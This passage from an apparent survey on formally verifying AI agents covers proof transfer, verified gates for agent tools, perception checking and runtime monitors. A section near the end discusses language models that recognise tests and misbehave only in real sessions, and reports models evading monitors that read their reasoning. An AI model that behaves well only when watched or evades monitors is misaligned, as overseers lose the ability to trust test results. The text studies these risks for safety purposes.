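| It sends the instruction | €0 | €900 | €900 |
| The provider charges €870 | €870 | €900 | €900 |
| The Airlock reserves €500 for the second night, sends the instruction and gets no reply | €870 | €1,400 | €1,400 |
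| It does the same for the third night and gets a reply | €870 | €1,900 | €1,900 |
| The provider charges €490 for each of these nights | €1,850 | €1,900 | €1,900 |

The last inequality, that reservations stay within the budget, is the contract, and the agent must prove it for every payment. Suppose the agent asks for another €200 before the last two charges arrive. Only €870 has left the account, but the reservations would rise to €2,100, so no proof exists and the payment does not go through.

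The middle inequality depends on how the Airlock handles payments. Ciliberto and colleagues prove a version of it from two conditions. The first is that only the payment tool can add entries to the ledger, and nobody can change or remove them. The second is that only the payment tool can send instructions, and it always writes the entry first.

The tool must write each entry before sending the instruction, and the entries must be permanent. If the tool sent the first instruction before writing the entry, the provider could charge €900 while the ledger still showed nothing. If it removed the second night's entry after getting no reply, the reservations would fall back to €900, and the agent could correctly prove that another €1,100 fits the budget. The provider might still charge the €500 for the second night, for a total of €2,500.

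The first inequality depends on the provider never charging more than an instruction allows. If the provider adds a €30 fee to a fully committed budget, the family pays €2,030 even though every proof was correct. The Airlock cannot prevent this. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest listing such assumptions before signing, with the evidence for each and who is responsible if it fails.

If all three inequalities hold when the contract closes, they also limit the charges that arrive afterwards, because no new instructions can go out.

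### Why the proof holds for every agent

Coverage and fidelity concern everything that can happen during a call, which might include other actions by the agent. If the agent could delete messages while a tool was reading the mailbox, the tool's model would have to allow for those deletions. The model could allow for only a particular agent's actions, but then every new agent would need a new proof. It could instead allow for anything that any agent might do, but if that included breaking the contract, no call would pass.

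Ciliberto and colleagues instead assume isolation. The agent can affect the record and the outside systems only through the calls that the Airlock runs for it. Each call's input is fixed when the call starts, and what happens during the call does not otherwise depend on the agent. Under isolation, anything that can happen during a call while the agent is running can also happen when the same call is made from the same state, with the same input, and no agent running. Proving coverage and fidelity with no agent present is therefore enough, and the result applies to every agent, including a hostile one.

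In the transition systems used so far, isolation holds by definition, because step(s, a) depends on the agent only through the action a. When an agent runs on a computer alongside other programs, someone has to establish isolation. People usually do this by running the agent in a sandbox, an enclosed part of the computer without access to the Airlock's files, memory or passwords.

Isolation is sufficient for the theorem but not necessary, because an agent may have direct access to a service if the models cover everything it could do there. Isolation also doesn't protect against other people's actions. If a relative can withdraw up to €200 from the family's account, the model has to include those withdrawals and the contract has to allow for them.

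### Reusing proofs, and what Lean checks

Many contracts involve the same few operations, so Ciliberto and colleagues divide the proofs into modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings. The modules describe different systems, whereas the chains of relations described earlier link models of the same system at different levels of detail. A combined record matches a combined real state if each part of the record matches the corresponding part of the state.

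Coverage and fidelity carry over to the combination if each module's proof allows for any changes that other modules' tools cause in it. For example, a provider may charge for an earlier payment while a booking is in progress, but the payment module's proof already allows for late charges. Adequacy still needs a proof for the contract as a whole, because two payment modules could each keep a correct ledger and together exceed a shared budget.

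Ciliberto and colleagues use Lean to check the agent's proofs, and they have also formalized their own definitions and proofs in it, with the assumptions stated explicitly. This gives strong assurance that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it does not show that the assumptions are true of a particular bank, hotel or computer.

Lean can also check that a contract implies a stated safety property, but someone has to decide whether that property is the right one. A contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, so the agent could satisfy it by booking a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest having other AI agents search for such cases before anyone signs. They have not yet measured how often agents can find the required proofs in time, or what writing contracts and finding proofs would cost.

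### The PocketFlow verification

Moon and Varshney applied their theorem to PocketFlow, an existing and very small framework for building AI agents. In PocketFlow, a workflow is a graph of tasks, and the agent's actions determine which task comes next. The agent has four types of action. Moon and Varshney's policy allows it to read files only within a given folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

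They describe PocketFlow's main loop as one transition system and the permitted behaviour as another, simpler one. Each step produces an event, such as reading a particular file. If the loop refuses an action, the event has no effect. Their refinement has three conditions:

1. The two starting states are related.
2. If two states are related and the loop takes a step in response to an action, the simpler system can take a step for the same action, with a related event, and the resulting states are related too.
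3. If the step in the simpler system obeys the simpler system's policy, the matching step of the loop obeys the loop's policy.

These are the start, move and safety conditions, except that the safety condition applies to steps instead of states. The policy can therefore govern the loop's actions as well as what it writes in its log.

The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It represents the agent as a procedure that returns an action but has no code. Dafny can assume only the result's type, so the proof has to cover every action the agent could return. Dafny then compiles the verified loop into the Python code that runs.

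The guarantee for the running program also assumes that Dafny's verifier and compiler work correctly, and that everything the agent can do to the outside world goes through the verified loop. Moon and Varshney call the second assumption effect exclusivity, and it plays much the same role as isolation. They recommend adding a sandbox for whatever lies outside the proof, such as faults in Python or the operating system.

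### A proof that left one rule empty

Because writing such specifications and proofs by hand takes a lot of work, Moon and Varshney had language models write them. One danger is that a model will look at the program and write a specification that merely restates what it does. They therefore had the model write the safety property without access to the code. Each specification then had to pass three tests before the final verification:

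- Dafny could read it and check its types within 30 seconds.
- Verification failed after they removed most of the invariant and emptied the proofs.
- Verification failed after a language model inserted a plausible error into the proof file.

The last two tests are meant to catch specifications so weak that almost anything would satisfy them.

Moon and Varshney tried this on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to help answer questions. They compared runs in which the model could read the code with runs in which it could not, four in all. Every path through the workflows passed the three tests, and Dafny verified the final proofs in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the pieces of text that language models process.

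One of these verified specifications had a rule that applied to nothing. In the second workflow, the agent may read only approved documents, but the template for the safety property had a list of tool calls and no list of documents. Without access to the code, the language model used the tool-call list to represent the documents, so the proof established that the agent read only approved ones. With access to the code, the model distinguished tool calls from documents and left the tool-call list empty. "Every tool call on the list is approved" was then true because the list was empty, and no rule restricted which documents the agent could read.

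The cart's model had the same fault when it left out the crashed state. The three tests missed the empty rule because they alter the invariant and the proof, which were both sound. Moon and Varshney propose a further test to check that each safety rule applies to something in at least one reachable state.

### A harness built on a Petri net

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses a Petri net to track what an agent may do. A Petri net is a diagram in which places hold marks. An event can occur only if certain places hold enough marks, and it uses up some marks and creates others. For example, an agent that releases software might need a human approval for each release. Each approval creates one mark and each release uses one up, so there can never be more releases than approvals. An "approved" flag would not ensure this, because the agent could rely on the same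 flag twice.

The distribution of marks at a given moment is called a marking. The relation pairs markings with states of the running system, including all its files, passwords and messages. Safety carries over from the net to the running system under four assumptions, and Gu and Zhu give examples of how each can fail:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Initial correspondence | The first marking describes the system's starting state | The net starts with an approval that nobody gave |
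| Step simulation | After every step, the updated marking describes the new state | The software mistakes a request about the live database for one about the test database |
| Safety reflection | If a marking is not forbidden, every state it describes is safe | The net does not forbid the markings that represent a leaked password |
| Complete mediation | The harness checks every consequential action first and registers every outside event | An incident suspends all releases, but the harness never learns of it |

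The first three are again the start, move and safety conditions. Gu and Zhu use the same induction as before for the proof, which they do on paper rather than in a proof checker.

The fourth assumption covers both isolation and events that the agent doesn't cause. A sandbox can keep the agent from acting on its own, but it can't ensure that outside events are reported to the harness. Tool call results already return through the harness, and human approvals can be set up to take effect only through it. The source of any other event must report it before the harness admits the next action. If the harness receives an event that the net does not allow, it stops and alerts a person, but an event that never reaches it triggers no alert. For suspended releases, Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness query the responsible system before each release.

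### Events that the harness cannot refuse

The harness can refuse the agent's requests but cannot prevent outside events, so it has to account for them in advance. Gu and Zhu first rule out the forbidden markings, then repeatedly rule out any marking from which an outside event could lead to one already ruled out, until there are no more to add. The harness refuses any action that leads to a ruled-out marking. The same procedure would rule out the water tank's state with level 9 and an open valve, because the tank overflows from there whatever the agent does next. Gu and Zhu also rule out markings from which the agent could no longer finish its task or stop properly.

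In the main example, new software must not go live while releases are suspended. In one design, a release finishes automatically once it has started. An incident could suspend releases before it finishes, so the software might go live at a forbidden time. The procedure therefore rules out starting any release, and no safe harness can let the agent release anything.

Gu and Zhu solve this by changing the environment. The software now waits in a staging area until the agent makes a separate request to publish it, and the harness can refuse that request while releases are suspended. The resulting net has 32 reachable markings, of which only two are forbidden, and the agent can do its job.

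In tests of the harness, a scripted agent ran 10,000 simulated episodes per setting and sometimes asked for a release too early. No release went ahead without an approval, as the proof guarantees, and the script completed every task. The harness refused about 1.5 harmless but premature requests per episode. The script always carried on after a refusal, which a language model might not do.

The proof holds for every agent, but how much the refusals delay an agent depends on its habits. Suppose an agent can reach its goal directly or through an intermediate stage. The stage is safe, but 99% of the agent's requests there are for something forbidden. If half of its initial requests are to enter the stage, the agent needs 51 requests on average to reach the goal under a harness that lets it enter, but only two under a stricter harness that keeps it out. Gu and Zhu show how to use an estimate of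 the agent's habits to find the safe harness that delays it least. A wrong estimate can increase the delay but cannot make the chosen harness unsafe, because that harness also refuses everything the original one refuses.

### How the three proofs compare

| Work | Related systems | Result | Main assumptions | Proof checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciliberto and colleagues | The outside systems and the Airlock's record of them | The real state is safe at every instant until the contract closes | Coverage, fidelity, adequacy, isolation, a working Airlock and proof checker | Lean |
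| Moon and Varshney | PocketFlow's main loop and a simpler description of permitted behaviour | Every event that the loop produces obeys the policy | All effects go through the loop, the policy is the right one, Dafny works correctly | Dafny |
| Gu and Zhu | The running system and the markings of a Petri net | The running system never reaches an unsafe state | The four transfer assumptions | People |

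All three results hold for any agent and any sequence of requests, but their relations differ in what they cover. For PocketFlow, Dafny checks the relation, but both sides of it are descriptions of software. The other two relations extend to banks, hotels and deployment services, where the match between the record and the real state is an assumption that one has to justify for each service. The payment ledger is a partial exception, because part of that match follows from how the Airlock handles its own instructions.

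The strength of such a guarantee also depends on which actions the agent can take. Moon and Varshney point out that a short list of specific actions allows a strong guarantee, while a single action that runs any command leaves the policy with almost nothing to restrict.

A gate has even less control over the content of permitted actions. Moon and Varshney's method doesn't cover whether the agent tells the truth, and Gu and Zhu's net doesn't detect hidden faults in approved software. Ciliberto and colleagues let the two sides appoint an expert for questions of judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. The expert can be a language model with fixed instructions, and its recorded verdict counts as correct under the contract. The proof shows that the agent complied with the verdict, which may still be wrong.

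If safety depends on which permitted action the agent chooses, no safety proof can cover all agents. One then has to prove something about the particular agent, which makes the perception condition necessary again.

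## Experiments on matching what the agent perceives

The transfer theorem requires paired states to give the agent the same perceptions, because an agent that perceives something different may act differently. The most cautious way to meet this condition is to build a model in which any perception can follow any other, so that the model can reproduce any reading from the real sensors.

### Trying every combination

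*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) takes this approach with agents that reason from explicit beliefs. Such an agent might believe a thruster is broken, aim to reach a certain position, and have rules for what to do in that case. A conventional control system does the steering. An "abstraction engine" between the two turns measurements into beliefs, for example a drop in fuel pressure into "thruster x is broken".

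The researchers read the abstraction engine's code to list every belief it can pass on. For the verification, they replace the engine with a small program that selects at random from this list each time the agent acts. A model checker runs the agent's actual code and follows every possible outcome of each random selection.

In such a model, a state is just a set of current perceptions, and every state can follow every other. Pairing each real state with the model state that has the same perceptions satisfies the start, perception and move conditions. But it does not ensure the safety condition, because the model contains only perceptions and so has no crashed state to pair with a real crash. Dennis and colleagues therefore prove that the agent never believes that something bad happens, or never takes an action it believes to be unsafe, rather than that nothing bad ever happens.

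Their simplest example is a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. The model checker showed that if the robot believes it can leave, it also believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty. It also showed that a robot that never believes it sees anyone will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares. To conclude that the robot actually finds the person, one needs three more assumptions:

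- the robot believes it sees a person exactly when there is one in its square,
- its beliefs about its own position are correct, and
- the person doesn't move.

A theorem prover confirmed that the conclusion then follows by logic alone. Without the last assumption, the conclusion does not follow, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already searched.

A second example was a program for satellites flying in formation, which its developers had already tested in simulation and on hardware. The model checker still found cases that the program didn't handle. In one, a thruster was reported broken again after the satellite had fixed it. In another, a report of a broken thruster arrived after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre. The developers added rules for these cases. Ordinary tests can easily miss such sequences, but an exhaustive search will find them if they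 are among the combinations it covers.

However, the list has to be short. With no thruster failures, the search covered 33 states and took 10 seconds. When any of the three thrusters could break, it covered 16,609 states and took 79 minutes, and it proved only that the satellite ends up believing either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. To prove that the satellite gets into position despite a broken thruster, the researchers had to let only one particular thruster break and assume that switching fuel lines repairs it.

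Shortening the list means the safety proof transfers to fewer real environments. A model in which only thruster x can break does not simulate a satellite whose thruster y can break too. The model also restricts timing by letting perceptions change only when the agent acts, as if its reasoning took no time. If a real warning arrives while the agent is still working through its rules, the model has no matching step. Dennis and colleagues state both restrictions, so an engineer can check whether they are acceptable for a particular satellite.

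The third example shows how such a result can fit into a larger proof. Other researchers had proved that cars with adaptive cruise control don't collide if they follow certain rules, one of which is to accelerate only at a safe distance from the car in front. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tries to reach the speed limit and responds to its driver. They proved that whenever this agent accelerates, it believes the distance is safe. The check included the case in which the driver is braking and accelerating at once, which a faulty sensor could report.

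The two proofs can be combined only if the belief "safe" is true whenever the agent holds it. That depends on the sensors and the abstraction engine, which the verification leaves out. A model that allows any report at any time doesn't connect reports to facts, so a proof in that model can't show that the reports are correct. For example, the cart with the dirty sensor would pass this check and still hit the wall.

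### How wrong a vision network may be

Closing this gap requires knowing how perceptions depend on the state, but this dependence is only partly known for a camera and a neural network. Even defining a lane in terms of pixels is hard. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* therefore starts from the controller and works out how wrong the network's estimates can be before the controller does something unsafe.

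For example, suppose a camera estimates the cart's distance from the wall, and the agent stops whenever the estimate is 100 cm or less. Beyond 40 cm, a single "go" can't cause a crash, so any estimate is acceptable. From 1 to 40 cm, the cart has to stop, so the estimate must be 100 cm or less. At 40 cm, the estimate can therefore be up to 60 cm too high, and closer to the wall the error can be larger. This means a model is safe if it allows any estimate beyond 40 cm and, from 1 to 40 cm, errors of up to 60 cm. The real cart is also safe if its network's errors stay within these limits.

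The method in the paper does this automatically for a car. It divides the car's states into cells and gives each cell i a set of permitted estimates:

M(x) = { z : ‖z − (Aᵢ m*(x) + bᵢ)‖ ≤ rᵢ }

Here m*(x) is the correct estimate for state x. The matrix Aᵢ and vector bᵢ come from a linear regression on the network's outputs, so the center of the set accounts for any consistent bias in them. An optimization program finds the smallest error that would make the controller break a chosen invariant from some state in the cell, and sets the radius rᵢ just below it. A verification tool checks the result together with the controller's code.

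The model is then safe by construction, but it may not describe the real network. For the simulation relation to hold, the network's output must lie in M(x) for every state and under all lighting and road conditions. The experiments only measure how often it does.

The main test used a simulated electric car that follows its lane using LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings. From the markings, the software estimates the car's distance from the center of the lane and its angle relative to the lane. The states covered distances up to 1.2 m and angles up to 15°, on roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. The invariant was that a tracking error combining distance and angle never increases from one step to the next.

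With the finest division, into 160 cells, more than 90% of the network's outputs fell inside the permitted set in several cells. Coarser divisions did worse because each cell's radius has to suit the worst state in that cell. Testing only on two-lane roads improved the match because the network's estimates vary less under less varied conditions.

In other cells the match was poor, especially near the center of the lane. A car with no tracking error can't reduce it, so even a slight misperception breaks the invariant and the permitted radius shrinks towards zero. The match was also poor where the car was off center but already heading back at the right angle, because distance and angle cancel out in the tracking error. When the researchers measured the tracking error by distance alone, the poor cells moved to a band along the center line. The network had not changed, so the poor matches came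 more from a badly chosen invariant than from bad perception. The pattern was similar for a robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco, tested in five simulated fields.

The researchers warn against reading a match of 90% as a 90% chance that the car is safe. They sampled positions and conditions evenly, and a real car doesn't encounter them evenly. The proof also needs every estimate in a run to lie in the permitted set, which becomes less likely as the run gets longer. On the other hand, an estimate outside the set often does no harm, because a small increase in tracking error rarely takes a car out of its lane. The percentage is more useful for finding situations where the network or the invariant needs work.

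### Sets that probably contain the true state

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, have the network return a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. They choose the set by conformal prediction, which works roughly as follows. The network scores each possible state. The researchers run it on labelled images it did not see in training, and find a cut-off that the true state's score reaches in, say, 95% of them. For a new image, the network returns every state whose score reaches the cut-off.

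The set is guaranteed to contain the true state with probability at least 1 − α, where α is 0.05 in this example. The guarantee requires no knowledge of how the network works or how the scene produces the image, but new images must come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The probability is also an average over all images, so the 95% guarantee would still hold if the set missed the true state half the time in one situation out of ten and never in the other nine.

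A shield then allows only the actions that are acceptable in every state of the set. An action is acceptable in a state if, after taking it, some policy keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps at or below a limit λ. If the cart's set contained both "far" and "near", the shield would allow only "stop". These sets are like the sets of possible levels in the water tank's table, except that they come from a single image instead of the whole history and can be wrong.

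For agents with perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n′ steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^n′

if the agent starts in a safe state and the shield always leaves it at least one action. Like the earlier bound for mismatched steps, this weakens quickly. With λ = 0.1, it is 41% for 5 steps and 96% for 30.

There is no such theorem yet for agents with imperfect perception. Each action the shield allows would be acceptable with probability at least 1 − α if the labelled images came from the situations that the shielded agent gets into. But the shield changes what the agent does, and so changes which images it receives. Scarbro and colleagues suggest running the shielded agent in simulation, collecting new images, recalibrating and repeating. They leave to future work both whether this gives the guarantee and any bound for whole runs.

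In the case study, an aircraft uses a camera to follow the center line of a taxiway. A simulated Turtlebot4, a small wheeled robot, stands in for the aircraft. The network sorts each image into one of 15 states, which combine five ranges of distance from the center line with three ranges of heading. The robot can go left, right or straight, and sometimes drifts in a direction other than the one selected. Calibration used 15% of the 5,500 images.

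To estimate the safety of whole runs, the researchers counted how often the network returned each set for each true state in the test images. They put these frequencies into a probabilistic model and used a model checker to compute the chances that, within 30 steps, the robot would fail by leaving the taxiway or turning too far, get stuck because the shield allowed no action, or complete the run.

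Requiring higher confidence made failure less likely, but it also made the sets larger, so the robot got stuck more often. At 99% and 99.5% confidence, it was very likely to get stuck and less likely to complete the run than a robot whose shield relied on the network's single best guess. Some of the reduction in failures at these settings therefore has little value, because a stopped robot can't leave the taxiway. At 95%, the robot got stuck less often than at the higher levels, and it completed its runs more often than the robot that relied on the single best guess. Getting stuck may be acceptable for an aircraft that can stop and call a human.

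These probabilities do not bound what a real aircraft would do. The probabilistic model draws a new set at each step, based only on the current true state. But images taken a moment apart look similar, so an error in one is likely to recur in the next, and several wrong turns in a row may be more likely than the model implies.

### The smallest model with the same perceptions

All these methods add perceptions to a model so that it covers those that occur in the real environment. Another question is how much of that environment a model can leave out without any agent perceiving a difference.

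Two environments are equivalent in this sense if, for every sequence of actions, each sequence of perceptions has the same probability in both. By the same reasoning as in the transfer theorem, each history then has the same probability in both environments for every agent, including one trying to find out which environment it is in.

The four states in Wooldridge's textbook thermostat example record both the temperature and who is Prime Minister. They can be reduced to two, because the Prime Minister has no effect on the temperature. In general, one can start by grouping all states that give the same perception. If some action gives two states in a group different probabilities of reaching any group, one separates them. When no more splits are necessary, each group becomes one state of the smaller model.

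Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study such reductions in *AI in a vat*, named after the philosophers' brain in a vat, which receives signals it can't distinguish from those of a real body. They aim to build simplified environments that can be used to test any AI agent. They find a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, so no one model is best for every purpose. Some models need the least memory, others show what an agent could learn about its environment, and others let researchers trace the causes of a bad outcome.

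A small example shows how much the first two can differ. A device has a lamp and two hidden states, idle and armed. When the device is idle, the lamp stays dark, and the device becomes armed with probability 1/2. When it is armed, the lamp flashes with probability 1/2 and the device becomes idle again. Otherwise the lamp stays dark and the device stays armed. A program that imitates this device needs to store only whether it is idle or armed.

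But an observer knows which of the two states the device is in only just after a flash, when it must be idle. After a flash and then n dark steps, the device is armed with probability n/(n + 1), so the probability of a flash on the next step is n/(2(n + 1)). This is 0 right after a flash, then 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. The prediction is different for every n, so a model whose states represent what an observer can know needs infinitely many of them. The two-state version takes much less computation to run, but its state doesn't show what the agent could have worked out by then.

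Making a model as small as possible can also remove the distinction between safe and unsafe states that a safety proof needs. Suppose one of the thermostat's settings slowly poisons someone in the next room. The agent never perceives this, so the smallest equivalent model merges states in which the person is healthy with states in which the person is poisoned. This model gives every agent the right perceptions but violates the safety condition. To avoid this, one can treat "safe" or "unsafe" as an extra signal that goes to the evaluator but not to the agent, and merge states only if they match in both this signal and the agent's perceptions, now and after any sequence of actions. The resulting model is larger but never merges safe and unsafe states.

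### When a language model recognizes a test

Developers often test a language model in an artificial environment and hope that it will behave equally well in real use. The test environment then serves as the environment model, and deployment as the real environment. If the text the language model sees in the test differs from what it would see in deployment, for example because a company name is implausible or a folder has only three files, the perception condition fails. Good behaviour in the test may still carry over, because the language model might ignore the difference, but the transfer theorem is no longer a reason to expect it.

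A language model's suspicion that it is being tested is a problem only if the model is more suspicious in tests than in deployment. If its perceptions were the same in both settings, it would be just as suspicious in deployment and would behave just as well there.

The size of this difference limits what a test can show. Suppose a language model recognizes half of its real sessions as real and takes everything else for a test. It then classifies 75% of an equal mix of tests and real sessions correctly. If it misbehaves only when it recognizes a real session, it passes every test and misbehaves in half of its real sessions. In general, if a language model can classify a fraction p of such a mix correctly, its failure rates in the two settings can differ by 2p − 1. Poor classification when asked does not show that the rates are close, because the model may be able to use clues that it does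 not report.

OpenAI studies a broader phenomenon it calls metagaming, which is any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario, including the thought that the scenario is a test of alignment. OpenAI says that metagaming is not harmful in itself, but that a model needs it to get around safeguards based on monitoring or training. During training, metagaming may also disappear from the model's written reasoning, where researchers look for it.

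In one test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra some very hard security problems and planted a second, illegitimate way to solve them in the software that ran the test. GPT-6 Astra never tried to use it, but in about half of the runs, its written reasoning discussed how it would be graded. Those runs are weak evidence about what it would do when it expects no grading. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that a model which shows no failures in tests may still be unreliable elsewhere, and that readers should weigh such results against the findings on evaluation awareness.

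OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, at least in some tests, while its results on most alignment tests were similar. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes the similar results as a sign that safety is getting worse. He also thinks it is safe to assume that, without a change of course, future versions will always detect when someone is testing them.

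The evidence doesn't fully support that prediction. More signs of awareness could mean that the newer model recognizes tests more accurately, or that it suspects a test more often in both tests and real sessions. Only the first would increase the mismatch. Telling them apart would require counting the same signs in real sessions, and that count would miss any suspicion the model didn't express. Either way, equally good test results are weaker evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra than for a model that could not recognize tests.

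Developers can reduce the mismatch by building tests from recordings of real sessions. The agent then perceives exactly what it would in the real environment, until it does something that isn't in the recording. After that, developers have to make up the environment's responses, and any of them could contain a mistake that reveals the test to the agent. A gate like the Airlock doesn't have this problem, because its safety proof holds for every agent.

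## Checking the environment's moves while the agent runs

The move condition requires the model to have a match for every real move, which nobody can prove for most physical systems. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) proposes checking the condition during operation. A small program called a monitor compares each observed move with the model. The proof applies as long as the moves fit. When one doesn't, a simple fallback controller takes over from the agent and, for example, brakes.

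The induction from the transfer theorem also applies to a single run. The run starts in a state that the proof covers, and the model allows every observed move. The run so far is therefore also a run of the model, which has no unsafe runs. This argument covers only the current run up to the latest check, whereas the transfer theorem covers all runs in advance. Its advantage is that it doesn't require a full description of the real environment.

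The monitor needs good measurements because it compares measured states. A faulty sensor can hide a bad move or make a normal one look wrong.

### Deriving a monitor from a verified model

The main example in Mitsch and Platzer is a water tank that can hold L liters. At least once every T seconds, a controller measures the level x and sets the flow f between −1 and 1 liters per second, where a negative flow drains the tank. The controller must keep f at or below (L − x)/T so that the tank can't overfill before the next measurement. With this rule, one can prove that the level in the model always stays between 0 and L.

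Checking whether the environment's moves fit the model can give a warning before the tank overflows. The simplest monitor, which checks only the safety property itself, would give one only after the level exceeds L, when the tank has already overflowed. Suppose a 10-liter tank contains 5 liters and the controller adds 0.5 liters per second. After one second, the level should be 5.5 liters. If the sensor shows 5.7, something is wrong, and there is still plenty of time to close the valve.

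ModelPlex derives the test from the model automatically, using a theorem prover:

1. It starts with the statement that some run of the model leads from the earlier measured state to the later one.
2. It replaces the model's loop with a single pass, because the monitor runs once per pass.
3. It fills in the measured flow f and the elapsed time t, and replaces the differential equation for the water level with its solution, x + ft.
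4. It removes everything that it can prove is always true. The rest is the monitor.

If x′ is the later level, the monitor for the tank checks that

−1 ≤ f ≤ (L − x)/T, x′ = x + ft, x ≥ 0, x′ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ T.

Each step of the derivation either preserves the meaning of the statement or makes it stricter. The monitor therefore never accepts a move that the model doesn't allow, though it may reject one that the model does allow. The monitor is also fast, because checking a formula like this for one set of measurements takes time proportional to the formula's length, whereas proving it for all possible numbers can take an enormous amount of computation.

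Real measurements will almost never satisfy x′ = x + ft exactly, so the fallback would take over constantly. The remedy is to include expected inaccuracies in the model, for example by letting a reading be wrong by up to a fixed amount, and to prove this looser model safe.

ModelPlex can produce three monitors for the same system:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before an action takes effect | Whether the verified controller could have chosen this action |
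| Prediction monitor | Before an action takes effect | Whether a limited deviation from the model could make the next state unsafe |
| Model monitor | After the environment has moved | Whether the model allows the observed move |

Because the controller monitor blocks unverified actions, the agent can be any program, as with the gates for software tools. The monitors' own code could still contain mistakes. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) address this with a chain of proofs, in three theorem provers, from the model to the executable controller and its monitors. They tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The remaining assumption is that the physical environment fits the model, which the monitors check during operation.

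### A train with weak brakes

A train is travelling at 20 m/s and must stop before a fixed limit on the track. In the model, its brakes slow it by 1 m/s². Stopping from speed v with braking b takes v²/2b, which is 200 m here. Once a second, the controller chooses between braking and accelerating at 0.5 m/s². If the train accelerates for one second, it covers 20.25 m and reaches 20.5 m/s, from which it needs another 210.1 m to stop. The rule in the train model of *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* therefore allows the controller to accelerate only if at least 230.4 m remain.

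If the rails are wet and the train actually brakes at only 0.8 m/s², it needs 250 m to stop. The model's safety proof covers a train that starts to brake with 200 m left, but the real train passes the limit at about 9 m/s and stops 50 m beyond it.

The model monitor detects the problem after one second of braking, when the speed should be 19 m/s but is 19.2 m/s. By then the train has 180.4 m left and needs 230.4 m to stop. The fallback is to brake, which the train is already doing, so it still overruns by 50 m.

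A monitor can detect a mismatch only after it has happened, so the fallback must still be safe at that point. This requires a limit on how wrong the model can be. If the brakes might be as weak as 0.8 m/s², the controller should accelerate only with at least 282.9 m left. The train can then still stop in time if the monitor detects that its brakes are weak.

In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer build such a margin into a model of a car by letting an unknown disturbance weaken the brakes by up to a fixed amount. They argue that leaving out a disturbance because it has only a 5% probability is unsafe, since it may still occur during a long drive.

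If the brakes can stay weak for a whole stop, the prediction monitor must allow for this in its invariant as well as in its prediction of the next second. Suppose it allows for weak brakes only in the prediction, then checks the predicted state against the old stopping distances. A train that starts braking from 20 m/s with 204 m left would pass this check, although it needs 250 m to stop if the brakes stay weak.

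If nobody can limit the deviation, no monitor can guarantee safety. Mitsch and Platzer point out that the fallback can then only reduce the danger as early as possible. Limiting the deviation also matters between measurements, when the monitor cannot observe the system.

### Assumptions about the driver

Monitors can also check assumptions made to keep verification manageable. Earlier work by Dennis and colleagues allowed every combination of perceptions. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) excludes some combinations from the model and uses a monitor to report any excluded combination that occurs.

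Their example is a cruise-control agent with four possible perceptions: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. They wanted to prove that once the agent has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always eventually either believe so again or be braking. With all combinations of perceptions allowed, the search covered 949 states and took about 20 minutes. They then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, which cut the search to 355 states and less than 5 minutes.

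Ferrando and colleagues generate both the restricted model and the monitor from a single description of the assumptions, so the two are less likely to differ by accident. They have not yet proved that the generated model always matches the description.

To test the monitor, the agent was changed so that it never overrides the driver. With this change, the property is false in general, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents the car from ever braking. It is still true in the restricted model, which contains no such driver. In a simple motorway simulation, accelerating in unsafe conditions caused a crash, and the monitor logged the broken assumption at the moment of acceleration.

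Such a log is useful in testing because developers can correct the assumption and repeat the verification. On a real road, logging alone would not stop the car. Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a human or a failsafe system, but as with the train, this works only if there is still time to brake.

### Learning without crashing

An agent that learns by trial and error normally has to crash to learn which actions cause crashes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) avoids this with ModelPlex monitors. As long as the environment's last move fitted the model, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits. The proof determines which actions are safe, and the agent learns which of them work best. If the model is accurate, the agent provably never reaches an unsafe state while it learns.

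One experiment tested this on a simulated car that had to follow another car. After training, each learned policy ran from 12,848 starting states, and the experiment measured how often the car crashed or followed properly. In the remaining runs, it lost the car in front.

| Training steps | Crashes without monitors | Crashes with monitors | Proper following without monitors | Proper following with monitors |
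|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,644 | 0 | 42 | 289 |
| 10,000 | 10,462 | 0 | 95 | 310 |
| 100,000 | 10,492 | 0 | 72 | 473 |

The monitors prevented every crash, but even the best policy followed properly from fewer than 4% of the starting states. The policies without monitors crashed from more than 80% of those states and hardly improved with training, so they were a weak baseline. The results are better evidence for the safety theorem than for the suggestion that monitors speed up learning.

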